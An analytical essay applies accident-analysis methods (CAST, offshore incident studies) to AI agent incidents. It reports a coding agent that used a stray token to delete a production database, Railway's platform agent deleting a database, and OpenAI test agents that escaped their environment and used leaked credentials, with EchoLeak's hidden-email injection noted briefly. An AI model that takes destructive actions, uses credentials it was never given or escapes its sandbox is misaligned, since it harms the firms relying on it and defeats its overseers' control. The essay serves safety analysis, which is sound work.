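An incident record describes a failure that has already happened, whereas a red team has to find a way to cause one. The failure usually occurred in circumstances no tester arranged, so the agent's design probably relied on something that was false at the time. The record seldom states what that was, so an auditor has to infer it from the events. How well they can do this depends on what the people involved have made public.

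### Working back from the loss

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is STPA's companion method for accidents that have already happened. It uses the same kind of control structure, so, as Mylius points out, a team that already has an STPA can start an investigation quickly from its existing diagram and list of unsafe control actions. Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, go through it in five steps:

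1. Assemble the basic facts, which are the loss, the hazard, the events, and the safety constraint (the rule that should have prevented the hazard).
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Analyse what each component contributed to the loss, and why.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback.
5. Recommend improvements.

The third step is the one that reveals assumptions. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, the analyst notes each component's responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, their context, and the flaws in its process model, meaning its incorrect assumptions about the process it controls. The analyst should presume that people acted reasonably and find out why their actions made sense to them. For example, writing "the crew should have checked the compass" criticizes the crew without explaining what they were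 relying on.

The lecture notes work through the crash of Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short, and nothing on the aircraft had failed. Construction had changed the route to the correct runway. The analysis, by a Comair pilot, lists false beliefs for almost every party, and many of them concern another party:

- The crew believed that their airport chart showed the route accurately.
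- The chart's publisher believed that its software always alerted staff to new airport data that needed their attention.
- The airline trusted the airport's recorded broadcast to pass on local notices, but the controllers had left some out.
- The airport believed that pilots would tell it if they were confused.
- Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration believed they had made it clear that two controllers should be on duty. The local facility took this as a preference and had one.

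Before the crash, an auditor could have checked any of these assumptions with the other party. For example, the airport could have asked some pilots whether they would report a confusing taxiway, and to whom.

An analyst can infer an assumption about the environment from an agent's action by asking what would have had to be true for the action to be safe. It's possible that no one consciously held that assumption, so it helps to keep the analyst's inferences separate from what a party has said it relied on.

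### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud host.

Press accounts get some of these details wrong. For instance, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes Cursor as Railway's product. The best sources are the founder's own account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane), and Railway's, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab).

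The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into a problem with a credential and decided to solve it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway. It needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, and Railway immediately deleted the volume, which held the production data.

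In CAST's first step, the loss is that rental firms could not see their customers' reservations. The hazard is that production data can be permanently deleted without anyone at PocketOS deciding to delete it. The constraint is that no request may permanently delete production data unless a responsible person has approved that specific deletion.

In the control structure, PocketOS gives the agent tasks and rules, Cursor adds its own rules and safeguards, Anthropic's model chooses the actions, and Railway carries out the requests it receives. The table shows what each party relied on.

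| Party | What it relied on | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (customer) | A token created for managing domains can't delete data. | Crane says so |
| PocketOS | The safety features of its tools will stop a destructive action. | Crane says so |
| PocketOS | Backups survive when a volume is deleted. | Inferred from Crane's complaint |
| Railway (cloud host) | Whoever sends a valid request to delete a volume means to delete it. | Abdelwahab comes close to saying so |
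| Railway | Customers notice how much access a new token has. | Inferred from Abdelwahab's account |
| Cursor (tool maker) | The model obeys written rules, and users restrict the commands it can run. | Inferred from the product |
| Anthropic (model developer) | Whoever deploys the model limits the damage a mistake can do. | A guess from its role |

Railway's first assumption had once been reasonable. Abdelwahab explains that the company's programming interface had always carried out any request with a valid token, and that customers' deployment scripts depended on this. Railway hadn't changed that part of the design when agents began using the interface. A person who types a command knows the reason for it, but an agent acts on its interpretation of a task. Abdelwahab concludes that the interface's assumptions "are getting stretched".

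Cursor's row is harder to fill in. According to a reply in the company's forum thread *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, Cursor's file-deletion protection covers the editor's built-in tools but not shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. For those, users have to choose a setting that asks for confirmation or allows only listed commands. PocketOS's agent sent its request with a shell command. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop such commands from destroying production environments, but doesn't say which setting PocketOS was using, so we can't tell whether a safeguard failed or was switched off.

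Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but quotes neither. The last row is therefore only a question to put to Anthropic.

### The agent's own explanation

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume. If that account is accurate, the agent mistook production storage for test storage, though it could have checked. The designers' own assumption was that the agent would check, or that something else would stop it if it didn't.

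The reply, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question that invited an admission. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision. A log of what the agent had read about the volume before it sent the request would be more informative.

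### Where the customer and the host disagree

Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations or environments, so every token has full access. Abdelwahab lists several levels of access, down to a single project or environment, and says that PocketOS's token had the broadest. But Abdelwahab concedes that the token-creation process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave a token more access than the work required. Both accounts support the first row of the table. Abdelwahab's concession is especially good evidence because it doesn't flatter Railway.

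They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, since Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them, and at first restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Railway recovered the data, which Leib says happened about half an hour after Railway's chief executive contacted Crane. So PocketOS's assumption about backups was false as far as Crane could see, but Railway had another safeguard that Crane didn't know about.

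Neither account is neutral. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Abdelwahab's article promotes Railway's products for agents.

### Checking the remedies against the list

CAST's fourth step is to examine the structure as a whole. PocketOS wasn't told what the token could do, and the agent wasn't told that the volume held production data. Railway also had a suitable safeguard, a 48-hour window to undo a volume deletion, but it covered deletions customers made through the website and not those requested by a program.

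Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs, so it no longer has to assume that every deletion request is intended. The new design relies on somebody noticing a mistaken request within two days. PocketOS would have noticed because its customers couldn't work, but a firm that lost a rarely used archive might not. Nobody noticed the pending change during Google's much longer delay.

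Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply, such as a code sent to a person's phone. That would again assume that people read what they approve. Limiting the token to domains would have been more reliable in this case, since the request would have failed no matter what the agent or its supervisor believed.

In an interview with Leib, Crane described the general problem: "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop". That's a good summary, but it's too broad for an engineer to test across a whole company. A more practical check is to list every token and see what each one can delete.

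### An agent that came with the platform

Railway customer johanstivenrengifo described a similar loss in a support forum post, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, apparently around March 2026. The customer had asked Railway's own agent to analyse a connection error. The agent reportedly deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. The disk held about 400 megabytes of backups of a production database.

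Railway had given its agent the tools it used, so this incident didn't involve a stray token. It is also less clear which assumption failed. Abdelwahab describes Railway's agent as holding all destructive operations for the user to review before they take effect. If it worked that way at the time, the customer may have approved the deletion without understanding it, and the design relied on users understanding what they approve. If the review step didn't exist yet or didn't work, the design relied on the agent treating "analyse" as an instruction to change nothing. The two explanations call for different repairs, but the forum thread doesn't show which is correct, since it has no public replies and the customer simply marked it as solved.

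### Agents that got out of their tests

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had got out of test environments. Unlike in the PocketOS case, the people who set up these environments were experts who expected the agents to look for weaknesses.

In its technical report on one incident, OpenAI describes agents it was evaluating in its research environment. A service supplied the agents with software packages under controlled conditions, and they unexpectedly began using it to communicate with one another. From 8 July they also exploited a vulnerability in the service to reach the public internet. There they found exposed credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and of other services. They used some of these credentials to get into the services.

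The false belief was that a service installed for one purpose could be used only for that purpose. OpenAI had installed the service as part of the controls, which may have made people less likely to see it as a way out. The word "unexpectedly" suggests a second belief, that agents would not use the service to contact one another.

OpenAI also describes outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model had to break into a simulated network. The model took two actions that the testers had not approved. It reused a token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view, and it made a server inside its test environment reachable from the internet, though the second action did not get it any further. Test designers might well consider what is on the internet in general, but far fewer would think of what other agents have left there, since such agents hardly existed a few years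 ago.

PocketOS's agent, the agents in OpenAI's environment and the model in the British test all used a credential that nobody had given them for the task. A developer who limits what an agent can do by choosing which credentials to give it is assuming that it won't find any others. That assumption was false in all three cases, and a developer can check it by searching everything the agent can read for working tokens.

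### What the databases hold

Public databases are the natural place to look for such patterns on a larger scale. The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in use. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is similar, and MITRE ATLAS collects attacks on AI systems. According to Ezell and colleagues, the first two take their incidents from news articles, and incident databases in general depend on what people have published or volunteered.

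The PocketOS deletion appears in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident records. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists it as Incident 1469, with three reports and a short summary of what the agent "reportedly" did. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-written summary and an explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The summary attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task" and omits the token's role. An auditor who read only that summary would look for better instructions and miss the more useful lesson about permissions.

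The AI Incident Database also has schemes for classifying incidents by sector, type of harm and the stage at which they occurred. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes the scheme that comes closest to recording causes. Experts record the system's goal, which is nearly always known, then the technology, which they can often establish, and finally the likely technical cause, which they have to infer because outsiders seldom know it.

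An auditor looking for hidden assumptions needs to know what conditions the system encountered, but technical causes describe the system itself. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two crashes involving the same automated vehicle. Another vehicle's unexpected braking triggered one crash, and a misidentified stop sign triggered the other. A classification scheme without enough context could code both as a collision that injured people because conditions differed from the training data. The record would then not show that the crashes involved different assumptions about the road.

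None of these schemes has a category for what the designers assumed about the environment. Walsh and Schulker came closer when they coded 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database for STPA's losses and hazards. They found seven kinds of loss and 14 kinds of hazard, with injuries and property damage the most common losses. They concluded that neither the losses nor the hazards were specific to AI. The unsafe control actions and scenarios may be specific to AI, and assumptions would show up there, but most entries don't include enough information to code them.

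They applied all of CAST to a single incident, in which a health system used a model to choose patients for extra care. The developers had trained the model to predict future costs from past insurance claims, using cost as a stand-in for medical need. This works only if equally ill people make similar claims. Some groups use less care than they need, so the model underestimated how ill they were, and Black patients in the programme were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

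The assumption is clear here because researchers later compared the patients' health with their scores. Even so, Walsh and Schulker had to infer, as outsiders, why the engineers chose cost. They suggest that the engineers had limited awareness of the social context and lacked a better measure.

### The missing facts

Ezell and colleagues say that public records of agent incidents lack activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of its tools. Their example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories don't show whether the model mistook these instructions for the user's or recognised that they weren't and followed them anyway. They therefore leave unclear whether the design relied on the model to tell the two apart or to refuse instructions that weren't the user's.

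Logs may also disappear before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the AI company kept nothing by default. If an agent discloses something in March and the person affected finds out in June, the evidence may be gone.

A log of an agent's actions can't show what its designers expected, and even thorough investigations often leave this out. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) revisits the 2014 explosion of a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Everyone there believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor, couldn't react with the catalyst. Scientists had once confirmed this in tests, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated them.

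Leveson praises the Dutch Safety Board for doing much more than listing failures. But the Board did not explain in its report why the control system had no emergency stop, and it wrote little about how the flaws got through the design review. Leveson thinks investigators working with a control structure would have asked the designers these questions. That is plausible, but they would have got answers only if the designers remembered and were willing to give them.

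Moerdijk also shows the value of recording near misses. The changed catalyst had already caused similar reactions at other Shell plants, where special conditions prevented an explosion. Leveson asks whether this information reached the company's safety records, and whether Moerdijk's designers checked those records or thought the information didn't apply to them. The AI Incident Database also accepts near misses, but newspapers are unlikely to cover them, for example when an agent almost deletes a database.

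Incident records also don't show how often people use an agent without trouble. Suppose two coding tools each have ten recorded deletions in a year, but one ran 100 million commands and the other ran one million. The second tool's rate is 100 times as high. Crane lists several earlier cases in which Cursor reportedly deleted files or ignored instructions, and calls this a clear pattern. Those cases are worth following up, but they don't establish a rate. Counts published by firms that sell security products for agents don't establish one either, and these firms have an interest in high numbers and choose what to count.

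### What 59 offshore reports yielded

Incomplete reports can still help identify kinds of assumption. Busby, Hughes and colleagues (2003), in *How Distribution in Human Problem Solving Imperils Systems*, examined four reports on major accidents and 59 incident reports on offshore oil and gas installations from a database of the British safety regulator. They studied how workers rely on things other people have worked out, such as procedures, labels and the layout of equipment.

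For each report, the researchers drew a simple network of causes and identified what the workers had relied on and how it had failed. They then wrote down the implied assumption; someone who reuses an old solution, for example, assumes that it suits the new conditions. They grouped these assumptions into about 30 types under three headings: that the technical system is reasonable, that the organisation is suited to the task, and that the people involved know what they need to know.

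Several of the types also fit agents:

| Implied assumption | Offshore | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is available is what is appropriate. | Workers connected a low-pressure line to a high-pressure one, the only one available. | PocketOS's agent used the token it found. |
| Identification cannot go wrong. | Workers cut a second pipe because it looked like the drain they had just cut. | The agent apparently took the volume for one that only staging used. |
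| Redundancy protects systems. | Before work with radiation, someone searched the area and someone else made an announcement. Both precautions failed, probably because people trusted the other one more. | Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own rules both depended on the model obeying them. |
| No signals means all is well. | A crane operator missed three calls to stop because the radio channel had failed. | The calendar agent gets no reply from Bob and treats the new time as settled. (Hypothetical) |

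The match is encouraging because it suggests that a list made from one industry's accidents can prompt useful questions in another. But it is also a little too easy to make, because the types are broad and anyone who already knows how an incident ended can find one that fits.

Busby and colleagues say they weren't trying to diagnose each failure definitively, and that an inference that could be true should be useful for thinking about future failures. That standard is suitable for producing questions but too low for producing statistics. They still ranked the types of assumption by frequency, so that people short of time could start with the most common, which was that systems are left complete. But they warn that the most frequent type may not cause the greatest losses.

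They built the types into a tool that shows the user a type of assumption with short accounts of the accidents behind it. At the time of the paper hardly anyone had used the tool, so it isn't known whether it helps designers find more assumptions. Some early users liked being reminded that implausible things happen, but others complained that the tool didn't tell designers concretely what to do.

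The offshore assumptions belonged mostly to workers, so Busby and colleagues had designers ask instead how the design is vulnerable to people making each assumption. The equivalent question for an agent's designers is how the design is vulnerable to the agent making each assumption. If PocketOS's engineers had asked this about "what is available is what is appropriate", they might have searched their files for tokens.

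Nobody seems to have done the same for agents yet, but existing incident records would be enough to start. For each incident, a coder could write one sentence stating what would have had to be true for the agent to act safely, name the party that relied on that assumption, and note whether the party has acknowledged relying on it. Two people should code each case separately, since their disagreements would show how much the results depend on the coder. The offshore reports had the advantage of describing the job the workers were doing, whereas an account of a deleted database often gives little detail about the task beyond calling it "routine".

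### Which failures get recorded

An assumption taken from an incident is harder to dismiss as far-fetched than an entry in a hazard analysis, because the failure has already happened. In early April, engineers at PocketOS could easily have dismissed the idea that an agent might search unrelated files for a token and use it to delete the production database, as one later did.

But incident records contain only failures that somebody noticed, traced to an agent and made public. PocketOS's loss was sudden and complete, and the founder knew at once which program was responsible. The post about it had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib. The calendar agent's disclosure of a medical appointment would probably never reach a database, because Bob might not mention it and the user might never learn that he knew. Records are therefore likely to overrepresent assumptions about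 deletion and underrepresent those about privacy, or about users whom an agent serves slightly worse than others.

When only one company can see an incident, others learn of it only if that company discloses it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's agents had used the wiki as a message board and that the company stayed quiet about it for weeks. During that time, other developers could not learn from the incident that agents with access to a public website might use it to leave each other messages.

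An incident can also expose some assumptions while hiding others. If Railway had rejected the token, PocketOS would have seen a harmless error message and had no reason to think about its backups. When a safeguard stopped an incident, an auditor should ask what would have happened without it, because the record can't show that.

### Would reporting duties fill the gaps?

Pittaras and McGregor note that the law has long required incident reports in aviation, and that these come with an analysis. Similar duties are beginning to apply to AI. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents. Under a 2025 draft of the code of practice that accompanies the Act, these reports would include the chain of events, as far as providers can reconstruct it, and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues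 observed that the EU had not yet explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on.

Such a duty should help with disclosure and logs, because a company that has to reconstruct events for a regulator has a reason to keep the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies include redacted logs and details of tools and versions in the report, and keep the full logs and records of design changes for investigators who ask. They also want companies to record how the agent gained access to each tool, such as through credentials from the user or developer, through an account the agent created for itself, or without credentials if the tool needs none. Their examples don't include a token the agent found in a file, which was central to the PocketOS and OpenAI incidents. People who design reporting forms also make assumptions about what agents will do, so the forms need an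 "other" field.

The Act's reporting duty will miss many cases. Its definition of a serious incident covers harm such as death, serious damage to health and serious harm to property. An incident that disrupts a small firm for a weekend might not qualify if the data is later recovered. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the duty may not cover some escapes from test environments. Near misses don't count as serious incidents, and reports to a regulator don't automatically become public.

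The duty also falls on the model's provider. In PocketOS's case that would be Anthropic, which didn't create the token, write Cursor's safeguards or decide how Railway handles deletions. Its report could be complete and accurate and still omit most of the assumptions in the table. To collect them, a regulator would also have to ask the tool maker, the host and the customer what each had expected of the others. Crane and Abdelwahab answered much of that question without being legally required to, but only because the dispute was already public.
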